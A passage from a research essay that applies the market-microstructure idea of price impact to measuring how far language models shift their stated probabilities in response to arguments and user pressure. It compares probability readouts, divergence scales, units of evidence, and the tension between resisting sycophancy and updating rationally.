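as long as the evidence has some bearing on the claim. Per unit of evidence, then, all ideal reasoners have the same depth. They differ only per raw argument (per toss, document or objection), because an argument is weaker evidence for someone who already knows most of what it contains. Kyle's market maker also follows Bayes' rule, and lambda varies between markets because a share is better evidence in some than in others.

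Economists who study how people update have a regression with this benchmark built in. As *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024) explains, David Grether's model from 1980 gives separate weights to the new evidence and to the starting probability:

log-odds after = α × ln(likelihood ratio) + β × log-odds before

Under Bayes' rule, both weights equal 1. An α below 1 means the person under-reacts to the evidence, an α above 1 means they over-react, and a β below 1 means they give too little weight to their starting probability. In that study, people estimated their starting probability by looking at a grid, so their reports contained errors, which the researchers corrected using the true value. A model's stated probabilities are also noisy, so estimating α and β for a model would need a similar correction.

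The coin example also shows why a small shift is hard to interpret. Suppose two models are given the same guidebook passage, and one lowers its log-odds by 1.10 while the other lowers them by 0.05. The second model may be giving the passage too little weight, or the guidebook may have been in its training data, in which case its 70% already takes the passage into account and should barely change. A higher depth per raw argument is therefore not always better.

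This ambiguity disappears with pure pressure, because any shift is unwarranted whatever information the model has. But a message of pure pressure contains no evidence, so the shift can't be divided by the amount of evidence, and pressure needs a different unit, such as the number of messages.

### Where the analogy strains

The most serious difficulty is that arguments have no natural size. An order for 150 shares is three times as large as an order for 50, whoever receives it, but nobody can tell just by looking whether one objection to the bridge claim is three times as large as another. Until someone supplies a unit for ordinary arguments, we can measure how far an argument shifts a model's stated probability, but we can't calculate a coefficient, which is the shift per unit of size.

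Models can still be compared on the same objection, whatever its size. If one model falls from 70% to 65% after an objection and another falls from 70% to 20%, their log-odds have shifted by 0.23 and 2.23, so the second model is about ten times as shallow for that objection. Researchers sometimes settle for comparisons even in markets, where every order has a size. *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (2026) estimated price impact for 11,898 contracts on the prediction market Polymarket. Each contract had at least 1,000 trades, far more observations than a conversation supplies, yet only 43% had a positive coefficient that the researchers could distinguish from zero. They caution that a straight line is only a local summary and use the estimates mainly for ranks and ratios.

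Arguments can also repeat or depend on each other. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) gives an example in which a persuasive claim raises a probability from 10% to 40%, and further context then cuts it to 20%. Without the claim, the probability is 8% whether or not the context is there. The context has a log-likelihood ratio of −0.98 with the claim and zero without it, so no fixed value could be right in both cases.

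Markets have a milder version of this problem. Peress and Schmidt (2021), in *Uncertainty about What's in the Price*, study traders who can't be sure whether their information is already in the price. After a recent rise, purchases move the price less than sales do, because the buyers may be acting on old news. For a language model, overlap between arguments limits the measure but doesn't make it unusable, because an experimenter can test each argument in a separate conversation or work out what each one adds to those before it.

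A model normally starts each conversation with no trace of the last, although some products store notes about the user. Rasooly and Rozzi needed 817 markets partly because they couldn't return a market to its earlier state and push it again. With a model, an experimenter can start from the same point a thousand times and change only the argument. The reset is mostly an advantage, but it means "permanent" impact can last only until the conversation ends.

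The starting point can drift even within one conversation. Geng and colleagues had models read long texts without anyone trying to persuade them. On some topics, the share of beliefs that shifted kept rising as the models read more, while on others, beliefs shifted early and then stayed fairly stable. Measuring recovery therefore requires a control conversation of the same length without the push.

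Unlike a market maker, a model loses no money when it is wrong. If a market's permanent impact broke the rule that Huberman and Stanzl derived, traders could profit from round trips until someone changed the pricing. If a model raises its log-odds by two after an argument and lowers them by only one when the user retracts it, nobody profits and nothing forces the model to become consistent. So the theory of what form impact must take mostly doesn't carry over. The method of measuring impact still applies, because it requires only an argument or other pressure and the model's stated probability before and after.

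The person arguing with the model has no budget either. In Hanson's market, depth makes manipulation expensive, but a user can repeat "you're wrong" to a model for free. If each repetition lowers the model's log-odds by just 0.1, 23 repetitions will take it from 70% to below 20%. A small coefficient for pressure therefore doesn't protect a model from a persistent user unless the effect of repetition fades. A model's depth can still be measured, but it doesn't make manipulation expensive as it does in the market.

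### Earlier uses of market making

*AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) already applied market making to beliefs, for a different purpose. It proposed training two models together. One predicts what a human will think about a question at the end of the process. The other writes whatever would make the human's opinion differ most from that prediction. The first model then predicts again with the new text, and this continues until its predictions stop changing. Hubinger hoped the final prediction would be what the human would think after hearing every relevant argument.

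In the market version, "yes" shares cost 70 cents, and a trader has $10, which is too little to move the price. But the trader can change the real probability of the event. If they can lower it to 20%, they should buy "no" shares at 30 cents before doing so. The $10 buys 33.3 shares worth 80 cents each on average, for an expected profit of $16.67. The further the probability ends up from the price, the larger the profit. In Hubinger's scheme, the probability is the human's opinion, and arguments are the actions that change it.

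This assumes price impact away, because the trades never move the price. The arguments do move the opinion, and the second model earns more the further they move it, but nothing in the reward accounts for how much evidence they contained. The scheme is also designed to find where an opinion settles, and a market's resting price doesn't reveal its depth. (A commenter on the proposal also warned that an opinion can stop changing without being correct.)

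Hubinger addresses the splitting of arguments into pieces, which matters for measuring them. A model optimizing for later rounds might give out its information in tiny pieces to earn more, so Hubinger requires it to optimize only for the current round. Splitting wouldn't affect a measurement in log-odds if the listener followed Bayes' rule, because the shifts from the pieces would add up to the shift from the whole argument. One would have to test whether this holds for language models.

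Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh extend the proposal to other kinds of decisions. In their example, someone who is rewarded as soon as they change the listener's mind does better by making the persuasive claim and leaving out the context. Their mechanism therefore values each argument in hindsight, after all the arguments have been made. This is closer to weighing evidence, but an argument's value depends on how much it improves a decision, so an argument that shifts a probability without changing the best choice has no value.

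Holmes's 2024 course project, *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*, showed that openly available models could play both roles, though without the training. *From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) then reported a larger experiment with no human in it. One copy of a model gave a probability, and another copy argued to shift it as far as possible. Each exchange ended after ten judgments, or earlier if the last three probabilities were within 0.2 of each other. Across five sets of questions, the accuracy of the Qwen models rose by 6 to 10 percentage points on average. The average change for the GPT models ranged from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 2.7, and one of them, gpt-oss-20b, became less accurate on four of the five sets.

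Each run of this experiment produces the data an impact study needs: a series of arguments with a probability before and after each one. Gho and colleagues compared the accuracy of the first and last judgments but didn't calculate a shift per argument. Their stopping rule would also be too coarse for measuring impact. A model that goes from 80% to 99% could count as settled, even though this is a shift of 3.2 in log-odds and would take evidence about 25 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. They also assumed that both copies would argue in good faith and left deceptive arguments for later work.

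### The nearest existing estimates

Three searches of preprints and one of the wider web turned up no study that estimates a price-impact coefficient for a model's beliefs. The closest match in form is Trust Elasticity, a measure that Qi and Lerman (2026, *Confident but Conflicted*) modelled on economists' elasticities. They asked four models to rate their agreement with 12 health claims on a seven-point scale, then challenged each answer with a counter-claim. Trust Elasticity is the number of steps the model moves toward the counter-claim, divided by the product of the source's authority and the evidence's quality, each graded from 1 to 4. This product serves as the argument's size, and is 1 for an anonymous Reddit user with a small pilot study and 16 for the World Health Organization with a large randomised trial.

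This has the form of an impact coefficient, but the units are arbitrary. Nothing shows that the second message is 16 times as strong as the first, and there is no estimate of how far a model should move. The averages are also hard to interpret. A model that moved one step after every message, regardless of source or evidence, would average 0.27. Llama 3.3-70B averaged 0.264 on clearly false claims, a score Qi and Lerman describe as near zero. On reasonable claims with overly absolute wording, it averaged 0.73, compared with 0.14 for Qwen3.5-9B. But each model wrote its own counter-claims, so part of the difference may come from the arguments.

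*Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) measures how far an argument changes a model's belief scores on a set of five queries. Its statistic doesn't show the direction of the change or account for the argument's size. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) had models decide whether to convict a defendant as evidence came in. All of them departed from the Bayesian pattern, even when instructed to follow Bayes' rule, and larger models reacted quite differently when the researchers varied the weights in Grether's model. A coefficient estimated under one set of instructions might therefore not hold under another.

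The most relevant estimate comes from *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025), which compares models' updates with those Bayes' rule predicts. The slope of actual updates against predicted ones would be 1 for an ideal reasoner, and it was lower for every model in the study. The paper does not establish why. The low slopes mean that the models reacted too little to evidence, but they could still react too much to insistence, which the study didn't test.

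## Measuring the shift and the size of the argument

An impact coefficient divides the shift in a model's stated probability by the size of the argument. The measured shift depends on how the experimenter reads the probability and on the scale they use for the change. The size of the argument depends on the choice of unit.

### Four ways to read the probability

The simplest way to measure a model's probability is to ask for a percentage, and this works fairly well for strong models. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked models about patients who might have kidney disease, players with hidden roles in the game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. They made 16 different requests about every case, some for probabilities and others for decisions or bets, and tested whether one underlying number per case could explain all the answers.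 For the most capable models it largely could, and the percentages those models stated were relatively good measurements of that number. Weaker models were much less consistent.

Stated percentages are coarse because models prefer multiples of five. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found this preference even on a scale from 3 to 38, where more than 58% of every model's answers were multiples of five and up to 21% of one model's answers fell outside the scale. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) collected 13,056 probabilities from each of several models, and those that wrote out their probabilities used fewer than 100 distinct values. If a model reports in steps of five points, the smallest visible shift in log-odds is 0.20 between 50% and 55%, but 0.75 between 90% and 95%. A model at 90% could therefore give some weight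 to a real argument and still answer 90%.

Answers also cluster at 0% and 100%. Jhang points out that a model already at 100% can't move up, so nobody can tell whether a supporting sentence influenced it. The log-odds of 100% are infinite, and if the experimenter caps the reading, the measured shift depends on the cap. A rise from 90% to "100%" counts as 2.40 in log-odds if 100% is treated as 99%, and as 4.71 if it is treated as 99.9%. Jhang tried asking for five estimates with weights and averaging them. Answers of exactly 0% or 100% became less common in all 15 set-ups, by between 6.5 and 39 percentage points. But the measured movement usually shrank too, by as much as 13.7 points in one set-up, so the same sentence can have different measured impacts depending on how the question is asked.

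Token probabilities avoid the rounding. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) shows the model an answer and asks whether it is true or false. The measure is the probability of the word "True" divided by the combined probability of "True" and "False", excluding cases where neither word is among the model's top predictions.

Researchers disagree about which of these readings is better calibrated, meaning closer to how often the model is right. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) found token probabilities consistently better on multiple-choice questions, while Atwell and colleagues chose stated percentages because earlier work had found the opposite. Kim and Kang offer a likely explanation, since changing the text before the answer changed which reading was better calibrated in 8 of their 20 combinations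 of model and question set. The two readings may also be only weakly related. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), the token probabilities of a model's answers explained only 4.9% of the variation in its stated confidence.

Sensitivity to the preceding text is a serious problem here, because an argument is also preceding text. In Kim and Kang's comparison, a change of prompt raised the average token reading from 0.149 to 0.732, or about 2.7 in log-odds, without any argument. That is a larger shift than the drop from 70% to 20% in the bridge example. Most of the change in their comparison came from the instruction, so an experimenter should at least keep the final question and its instructions identical before and after the argument.

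Repeated sampling requires only the model's answers, but it requires many of them. If the true rate is 70%, ten yes-or-no answers give a standard error of about 14 percentage points. That is enough to notice a fall to 20%, but detecting a fall to 65% with reasonable confidence would take roughly 700 answers before the argument and 700 after it.

A harder problem is that how often the model answers "yes" may not match the probability it assigns to "yes". If a model puts the bridge claim at 70% and always picks the likelier answer, it will answer "yes" every time, and it will still do so if an argument lowers that probability to 55%. Smolin and Wilder found that the decisions of strong models come closer to this kind of threshold rule than those of weak ones. Counting answers may therefore become less informative as models improve. Asking for a percentage many times and averaging the results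 avoids this problem.

Atwell and colleagues tried the shortcut of asking a model how many times out of ten it would say a claim was true. They compared this with asking directly for a percentage, either once or five times. Under each method, the model gave the probability of a claim, the probability of some evidence if the claim was true and if it was false, and the probability of the claim given the evidence. They measured error as the typical gap between the last answer and the value Bayes' rule gives from the other three. The error averaged 0.31 for direct questions, whether asked once or five times, and 0.43 when models predicted their own answers. GPT-4o-mini's error rose from 0.20 with direct questions to 0.42 with the shortcut, while Llama 3.2 3B's fell slightly.

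The error measures only whether the answers are consistent with each other. A model that answered 50% to every question would have an error of zero, even though those answers wouldn't be sensible. The result is still a good reason to avoid the shortcut.

The last option is to have another model read the reply and judge the probability. In *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion* (2025), the judge sees a statement and the speaker's previous belief strength, then writes a new one. Showing the judge the old number may pull the new one toward it. The reply can also mislead the judge, because a model could reject an argument in words while its position shifts. For this reason, *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* ignores what the model writes in response to persuasion and asks it the question again. A judge is most useful for conversations that have already ended without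 anyone asking for a probability.

### Separating a shift from noise

A model can give different percentages for the same claim even when it is given no argument. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, confidence ratings from two runs on the same questions and answers had a correlation of 0.63, so one run explained only about 40% of the variation in the other.

Suppose a model's percentage for the bridge claim varies between runs with a standard deviation of six points. The difference between one reading before an argument and one after it then has a standard deviation of 8.5 points, so a fall from 70% to 60% could easily be chance. With 20 readings on each side, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of 1.9 points, and the same fall is clearly real. Averaging repeated readings therefore gives a more precise estimate of the shift, and their spread shows how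 large a shift must be to distinguish it from chance.

A model's temperature setting controls how random its choice of words is. At zero, a model will usually repeat its answer, which hides the noise without removing it, because that answer may still depend on incidental details of wording. When Atwell and colleagues measured how far Llama 3.2 1B moved toward a user's stated view, they got 1.16 in log-odds from single readings at temperature zero and 0.51 from five readings at a higher temperature. For GPT-4o-mini, the figure rose instead, from 0.40 to 0.56.

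A model's readings vary with the wording of the prompt as well as with the random choice of words in its output. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, estimated the variation due to wording for each model and used it as the standard for deciding whether two readings were equivalent. In one experiment they replaced the new evidence with a passage of the same length about a quiet town library. Any shift after such a passage comes from adding text, and an experimenter should subtract it from the shift after an argument of that length.

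### Choosing a scale for the shift

Suppose one argument raises a probability from 0.50 to 0.60 and another raises a probability from 0.89 to 0.99. Both shifts are ten percentage points, but on other scales the second is four to six times as large.

| Scale | 0.50 to 0.60 | 0.89 to 0.99 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability difference | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| KL divergence | 0.020 | 0.081 | 4.0 |
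| Share of the remaining room | 0.20 | 0.91 | 4.5 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.0051 | 0.0257 | 5.1 |
| Log-odds difference | 0.41 | 2.50 | 6.2 |

The share of the remaining room is the rise divided by the largest rise possible. This measure comes from one of nine persuasion tests that Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie ran on the same 15 models (*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, 2026).

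KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler, is a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, use it to define the persuasion score of a piece of text. If p(a) is the probability of answer a without the text and p′(a) is its probability with the text, the score is

persuasion score = Σ p′(a) × ln(p′(a) / p(a))

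where the sum runs over all possible answers. A score of zero means that the text changed nothing. The susceptibility score of a question is the average persuasion score over many texts, so it is an average impact per text.

Du and colleagues tested these scores on 122 kinds of question, such as a country's official language, with both real and invented names. If knowledge makes a model harder to move, real names should have lower susceptibility scores. In Pythia 6.9B, they were clearly lower for 73 of the 122 kinds when the questions were open-ended and for 61 when they were yes-or-no. The persuasion score was less reliable on yes-or-no questions. Texts that persuaded the model had clearly higher scores than those that didn't for 59% of the open-ended questions but only 34% of the yes-or-no ones. Du and colleagues suspect that a word such as "not" or "definitely" can tilt the model toward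 "No" or "Yes" regardless of what the text means.

KL divergence is never negative, so it doesn't show whether the model moved toward the argument or away from it. It also depends on the order of the two distributions. The rise from 0.89 to 0.99 scores 0.081, but the fall back to 0.89 scores 0.169. Jensen–Shannon divergence, the measure in *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM*, compares each distribution with the average of the two. It gives the rise and the fall the same score, but it doesn't show the direction of the change either.

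The log-odds difference is the natural choice for an impact coefficient because it has a sign, sums to zero when a probability moves and then returns to its starting point, and equals the strength of evidence that would justify the move. However, it magnifies errors near 0% and 100%. Reading 99.5% as 99% is an error of 0.70 in log-odds, while reading 50.5% as 50% is an error of 0.02. The measure therefore works best on claims that start well away from those extremes, and a study should report the probabilities too. If the question is how much a user's decisions would change, the difference in probability may be more useful, because a bet that pays $1 gains ten cents in value from any ten-point rise.

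Even in log-odds, the same message can produce different shifts from different starting points. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, gave models a proposed answer to a problem and compared its log-odds, relative to the correct answer, before and after. Their model of the result is

log-odds after = w × log-odds before + effect of the message

Under Bayes' rule w is 1, but on arithmetic problems it was between 0.20 and 0.65 in all nine models. Suppose w is 0.4 and the message adds 1. An answer that starts at −1 ends at 0.6, a shift of 1.6, while an answer that starts at +1 ends at 1.4, a shift of 0.4. An experimenter who subtracts the first reading from the second would conclude that the message was four times as powerful in the first case. The weight w plays the same part as β in Grether's model, and it is better to estimate it from many starting points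 than to assume it is 1.

### The targeted persuasion score

Many questions have more than two possible answers, and some wrong answers are closer to the right one than others. In *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025) designed the targeted persuasion score for these cases. It measures how much closer a text moves the model's answers to a target the experimenter chose.

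The score uses the Wasserstein distance, which treats probability as a pile of earth that someone has to move. The experimenter sets a cost c(x, y) for moving one unit of probability from answer x to answer y. A plan γ(x, y) specifies how much to move between each pair of answers, so that the pile starts as distribution P and ends as distribution Q. The distance is the total cost of the cheapest plan:

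W(P, Q) = minimum over all plans of Σ γ(x, y) × c(x, y)

If P is the model's distribution over answers without the text, P′ is its distribution with the text, and T is the target distribution, then

targeted persuasion score = W(P, T) − W(P′, T)

The score is positive if the text moved the model toward the target and negative if it moved the model away.

For film ratings from 0 to 9, the distance between two ratings is their difference divided by 9. Suppose the target puts 100% on a rating of 9, and a model puts 60% on 3 and 40% on 6. The model's distance from the target is 0.6 × 6/9 + 0.4 × 3/9, or 0.53. After a favourable review, the model puts 20% on 3 and 80% on 6, which lowers the distance to 0.40. The score is the reduction in distance, 0.13, even though the model still puts 0% on 9.

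In the simplest version, the target is one answer, and every other answer is at a distance of 1 from it. The distance between the stated probabilities and the target is then one minus the target's probability, so the score is the rise in that probability. For a yes-or-no claim, this is again the probability difference, and the two shifts in the table both score 0.10. The full version adds information only when there are at least three answers.

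Nguyen and colleagues tried the simple version on Qwen 2.5 7B, using 500 questions about official languages. They put a false statement before each question, for example that Brazil's official language is French, and made the false answer the target. They then recorded the score and the model's top answer. Scores were generally higher when the model adopted the false answer. But some statements scored high even when the model gave a different answer, because they had raised the probability of the false answer considerably without making it the top answer. A test that only counts answer flips would miss these shifts.

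Another hidden effect appeared with film reviews. A single negative review in a set of ten influenced the score more at the beginning or end of the set than in the middle, but the ratings the model actually gave showed no such pattern.

The score needs a finite list of answers, so it doesn't apply directly to free text. The experiments also used only the probabilities of the next token, which can't distinguish between two answers that start with the same token.

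### Counting text, turns and examples

Most units for the denominator are either things anyone can count or estimates of how much evidence an argument contains.

Tokens are the easiest unit to count. Geng and colleagues used them to track how beliefs shifted as models read more text. A coefficient per token shows how much a given amount of reading moves a model, so it allows a fair comparison between long and short conversations. But it is a poor measure of response to arguments. The sentence saying that the 1900 guidebook omits the bridge gives strong evidence in a dozen words, and padding it to a page would make the same evidence look weak per token. Models also split text into tokens differently, so words or characters are better for comparing them.

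*Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* records the turn at which a model changes its answer, which measures how long the model keeps its original answer. A count of turns makes sense only when the messages are similar, since one message may contain almost no argument and the next a mathematical proof. The study records a belief that never changes as a 6, one more than the number of its last check, so any average that includes such beliefs depends on when the checks stopped.

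Examples are a much better unit when they really are alike. Li and colleagues used coin tosses. They told models about n earlier tosses, of which a share h were heads, and then showed them m new tosses, of which a share k were heads. Starting from no knowledge of the coin, an ideal reasoner would estimate the probability of heads as

(nh + mk + 1) / (n + m + 2)

The old share h has weight n/(n + m + 2) and the new share k has weight m/(n + m + 2). Dividing the first weight by the second and multiplying by m gives n, the number of earlier tosses. For a model, regressing its estimates on h and k gives the two weights as slopes, and the same calculation then gives the number of new tosses its existing belief is worth. This measures depth in observations rather than shares.

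The weight that models gave to earlier evidence depended heavily on its form. Across nine models, 64 earlier tosses counted for as much as 20 to 53 new ones when the model saw the full sequence, and 9 to 151 when it saw only the totals. Larger models were no closer to 64. In five of the six models that the researchers ran themselves, estimates that had been the same for a sequence and a summary moved apart by factors of 1.6 to 2.5 after the same 16 new tosses. When models first wrote out the counts in their reasoning, the 64 tosses counted for as much as 58 to 67 new ones in either form.

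The measured strength of a model's belief also depended on the question used to measure it. Li and colleagues told models the coin's probability of heads and asked for either the expected number of heads in 100 tosses or the probability that the next toss would be heads. An ideal reasoner's answers to both questions would imply the same probability. But with one question, no evidence changed the model's answer, and with the other, its belief had the same weight as 54 tosses of evidence.

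Ordinary arguments are rarely as uniform as coin tosses, and even the effects of fairly similar ones, such as film reviews, don't simply add together. Nguyen and colleagues found that ten negative reviews had about the same effect as one. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) uses a formula in which log-odds rise less than proportionally with the number of examples. Anyone reporting a coefficient per example therefore needs to state how many examples the model saw.

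### Measuring the evidence in an argument

A judge can rate the strength of any argument, including those about values or predictions, where nobody can calculate a likelihood ratio. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026), researchers added subtle, moderate or strong evidence that a patient's breathing was getting worse or better. Stronger evidence produced a larger revision of the estimated risk in 99.9% of the worsening cases and 97.6% of the improving ones. The model also revised by different amounts for worsening and improving evidence of the same grade. The grades don't show whether this is a bias or whether the "strong" evidence of worsening was simply stronger than the "strong" evidence of improvement.

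Numerical ratings have the same problem. *Belief Engine* (2026) describes a debating system that adds argument scores to an agent's log-odds without a calibrated model of likelihoods. Its designers wanted people to be able to trace changes of position, and the scores are fine for that. But dividing a shift by these scores would mean assuming that an argument with a score of 8 contains twice as much evidence as one with a score of 4.

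A judge may also rate the wrong thing. *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (2026) has a model rate a message from 1 to 10 by its potential to change someone's opinion. Dividing a shift by this score would show whether a model moves as far as the judge expects a person to move. A manipulative message with no evidence could get a 9, and a large shift in response would then look normal. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026) expressed the same beliefs in 17 ways, varying features such as certainty and tone. Some phrasings persuaded the 16 models more consistently than others. If a judge gives confident wording a higher score, dividing by that score would hide this effect, so it is safer to have judges rate a neutral paraphrase.

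The stated reliability of a source is more exact. As Kumaran and colleagues' latitude questions showed, an adviser who is right 70% of the time on a choice between two options supplies 0.85 units of log-odds. Kawada and Kellis give the formula for questions with more options. If the source is right with probability r, and e is the probability that a wrong source would give this particular answer, then the size of its evidence is

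ln(r / (1 − r)) − ln(e)

With four options and errors spread evenly over the three wrong ones, e is 1/3, and the same 70% adviser's evidence has a size of 1.95. Errors are often not spread evenly. In one of Kawada and Kellis's examples, a calculator reports that 4 × 28 + 15 is 137 instead of 127. If half of all wrong answers to that sum were 137, a report of 137 from a 70% source would have a size of 1.54. If only one wrong answer in a hundred were 137, the size would be 5.45. Stating the source's accuracy but not its typical mistakes therefore doesn't fully determine the size of the evidence. The unit also measures only testimony, not arguments that give reasons, and a model may not believe the stated accuracy.

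For an argument with reasons, the experimenter can ask the model how likely the evidence is if the claim is true and if it is false, as Atwell and colleagues did. The log of the ratio of these two probabilities is the size of the argument, which is used as the denominator. This allows for what each model already knows, so a model that had the guidebook in its training data can rate the passage as weak evidence. However, it only tests whether a model's shift matches its own estimates. A model that rates an insult as nine times as likely when a claim is false would be consistent in dropping from 70% to 21% after one. The size is also noisy when the evidence is unlikely either way, since mistakenly estimating one of the probabilities as 2% instead of 1% changes it by 0.69.

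*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* takes the likelihoods from the probabilities the model assigns to the words of the evidence, rather than asking the model for them. Those probabilities depend on phrasing as well as on facts. The study's main statistic is the correlation between the predicted and actual updates. It can't serve as an impact coefficient, because a model that always moved half as far as it should would still have a correlation of 1.

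Outside raters could supply likelihoods that don't depend on the model under test, but people seem to find this difficult. Jhang cites a pilot study in which they struggled to agree on probabilities, so the researchers asked them to compare pairs instead. Raters agree more easily on which way a piece of evidence points. Atwell and colleagues had one person check 30 pieces of generated evidence. That person judged at least 80% of them coherent and pointing in the intended direction, which confirms the sign of the denominator but not its size.

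When the truth is known, researchers can check the size of a model's updates against outcomes instead of using raters. Igoe and colleagues showed models experimental results one at a time and asked for the probability of a biological hypothesis that a separate experiment had already tested. They grouped the updates by size and measured how much more often the hypotheses were true after large updates than after tiny ones. If updates are the right size on average, a one-unit update should go with a one-unit rise in the log-odds that the hypothesis is true. The rise was smaller than that for every model. It was 0.13 for Qwen3-30B without reasoning, which means its updates were about eight times too large, and 0.89 for a version trained to give accurate probabilities. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol fell in between.

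These slopes are below 1, like those in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, but they mean the opposite. That study predicted the model's update from the evidence, so a low slope meant that the model reacted too little. Igoe and colleagues predicted the truth from the model's update, so their low slopes mean that it reacted too much. Both results could be right, since the models and tasks were different. Noise in the readings also lowers both slopes, so unstable answers could partly explain why they are below 1. Igoe and colleagues' method needs thousands of similar questions with known answers and doesn't measure the size of any single argument.

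The same study tested whether the effects of separate pieces of evidence add up, as they must for any unit of evidence to work. It compared the effect of showing a supporting and an opposing result together with the sum of their separate effects. For untrained Qwen3-30B without reasoning, the two differed by 7.5 decibans, or 1.7 in log-odds. Training the model to write accurate probabilities reduced the gap to under one deciban. So adding the separate effects of two arguments doesn't necessarily give their combined effect, at least for an untrained model.

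### Effort as a unit

Someone who wants to talk a model out of a correct answer cares more about how long it will take to find an argument that works than about how much evidence the argument contains. The denominator can then be the number of drafts they try, or the time or computing power they use. This is the closest equivalent to the cost of moving a price in Hanson's market. By this measure, a model that changes its answer on the third draft is shallower than one that keeps it through three hundred, regardless of what the drafts contain.

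But the number depends on the searcher, and skill at persuasion doesn't transfer well between tasks. When Dementaviciute and colleagues ranked 15 models as persuaders with nine published tests, the rankings from the eight reliable tests had an average correlation of only 0.25. Seven models came first on at least one test, and Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another. The rankings disagreed partly because some models refused the manipulative tasks. A model that looks deep may therefore have faced a searcher that was bad at the task or refused it.

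Searching through many drafts also favors those that scored high by chance. If 100 drafts have no effect, and each measured shift has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 in log-odds, the top-scoring draft will appear to move the model by about 0.75. The experimenter has to test that draft again in new conversations before counting it as a success.

### Matching the unit to the question

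Two models can be compared on the same messages without a unit for the size of the argument. Other questions require one, and coefficients in different units can't be compared.

| Question | Suitable unit |
|---|---|
| Does the model react too much or too little to evidence? | Log-likelihood ratio, from a source's stated reliability or from known outcomes |
| Does it follow its own view of the evidence? | Log-likelihood ratio, from the model's own answers |
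| Do stronger arguments move it further? | Judged strength, used only for ranking |
| How firmly does it hold an estimate based on data? | Number of new observations |
| How long does it hold out against insistence? | Turns with similar messages |
| How far does it drift as a conversation gets longer? | Tokens, or words when comparing models |
| How hard is it to talk out of a correct answer? | Drafts, time or computing power spent by a named searcher |

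## Separating warranted updates from excess movement

A model that never changed its probabilities would have an impact coefficient of zero in every unit, but nobody could correct its mistakes. Low impact is good only when a message deserves little weight, so training a model to resist users can make the model worse.

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, trained four small open models to keep correct answers when a user disagreed without giving evidence. They then tested whether the models would still correct a wrong answer after reading a reference note. The training made models give way less often in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. In 9 of those 12, the model also became less likely to accept the note in at least one of its two wordings. In the worst case, Llama 3.1 8B abandoned correct answers 33 percentage points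 less often but corrected wrong ones 54 points less often. The same model improved in both respects on another question set, so the trade-off isn't inevitable. However, training for both goals at once still failed to improve both in 7 of the 16 combinations.

Larger models show the same pattern without further training. When Shapira and colleagues added instructions against sycophancy to the prompts of frontier models, the models adopted fewer of the user's claims, but also fewer claims from experts, textbooks and tools. The two drops were correlated at 0.87. In open models, setting a tiny group of weights that supported sycophancy to zero left most other abilities intact but also weakened the models' response to corrections from reliable sources.

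A model's readiness to give way is therefore different from its ability to tell good challenges from bad ones. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, measured the two separately by sending seven models the same kinds of challenge on questions they had answered correctly and on questions they had answered wrongly. If H is the share of correct challenges a model accepts and F is the share of incorrect ones, its discrimination is

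d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. A model that accepts 80% of correct challenges and 20% of incorrect ones has a d′ of 1.68. A model that accepts 50% and 5% has a d′ of 1.64, so it discriminates about equally well but gives way much less.

The researchers also tried telling models to revise an answer only if a re-check or a checkable argument supported the change. When users claimed authority, this instruction cut the share of incorrect challenges that Llama 3.3 70B accepted from 97% to 11%, but also the share of correct ones from 99% to 38%. GPT-6 Luna accepted fewer challenges of both kinds and did not get better at telling them apart. Both changes would have looked like successes if the test had counted only abandoned correct answers.

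### The observed-to-warranted ratio

Discrimination doesn't show whether a model moves the right distance. For that, one can divide the shift the model made by the shift that Bayes' rule gives:

ratio = observed shift / warranted shift

The ideal ratio is 1. A ratio above 1 means the model's probability moved too far, and a ratio between 0 and 1 means it moved too little, which psychologists call conservatism. A negative ratio means it moved in the wrong direction. Kyle's market maker would score 1 because it follows Bayes' rule.

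The 1900 guidebook warranted a shift of −1.10 in log-odds, from 70% to 44%. A model that fell to 20% after reading it would have a ratio of 2.0, and a model that fell only to 65% would have a ratio of 0.2. The second model would have ignored most of the evidence, even though its steadiness looks admirable.

Experiments on people use the same standard. In *Fooling Yourself* (2026), each clue should have moved a participant's log-odds by 0.41, the logarithm of 1.5. The participants' updates departed from Bayes' rule in all three versions of the experiment.

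Pure pressure warrants no shift, so the ratio of observed to warranted shift would require dividing by zero. The excess shift, which is the observed shift minus the warranted one, avoids this problem. It is also less sensitive to measurement error when the evidence is weak. An error of 0.2 in the observed shift changes the ratio by 0.18 if the warranted shift is 1.10, but by 2 if the warranted shift is 0.10. In ordinary conversations, researchers must first identify which messages warrant a shift. Botas and colleagues use a judge model to decide whether a user's message contains evidence credible and new enough to move a well-informed reader.

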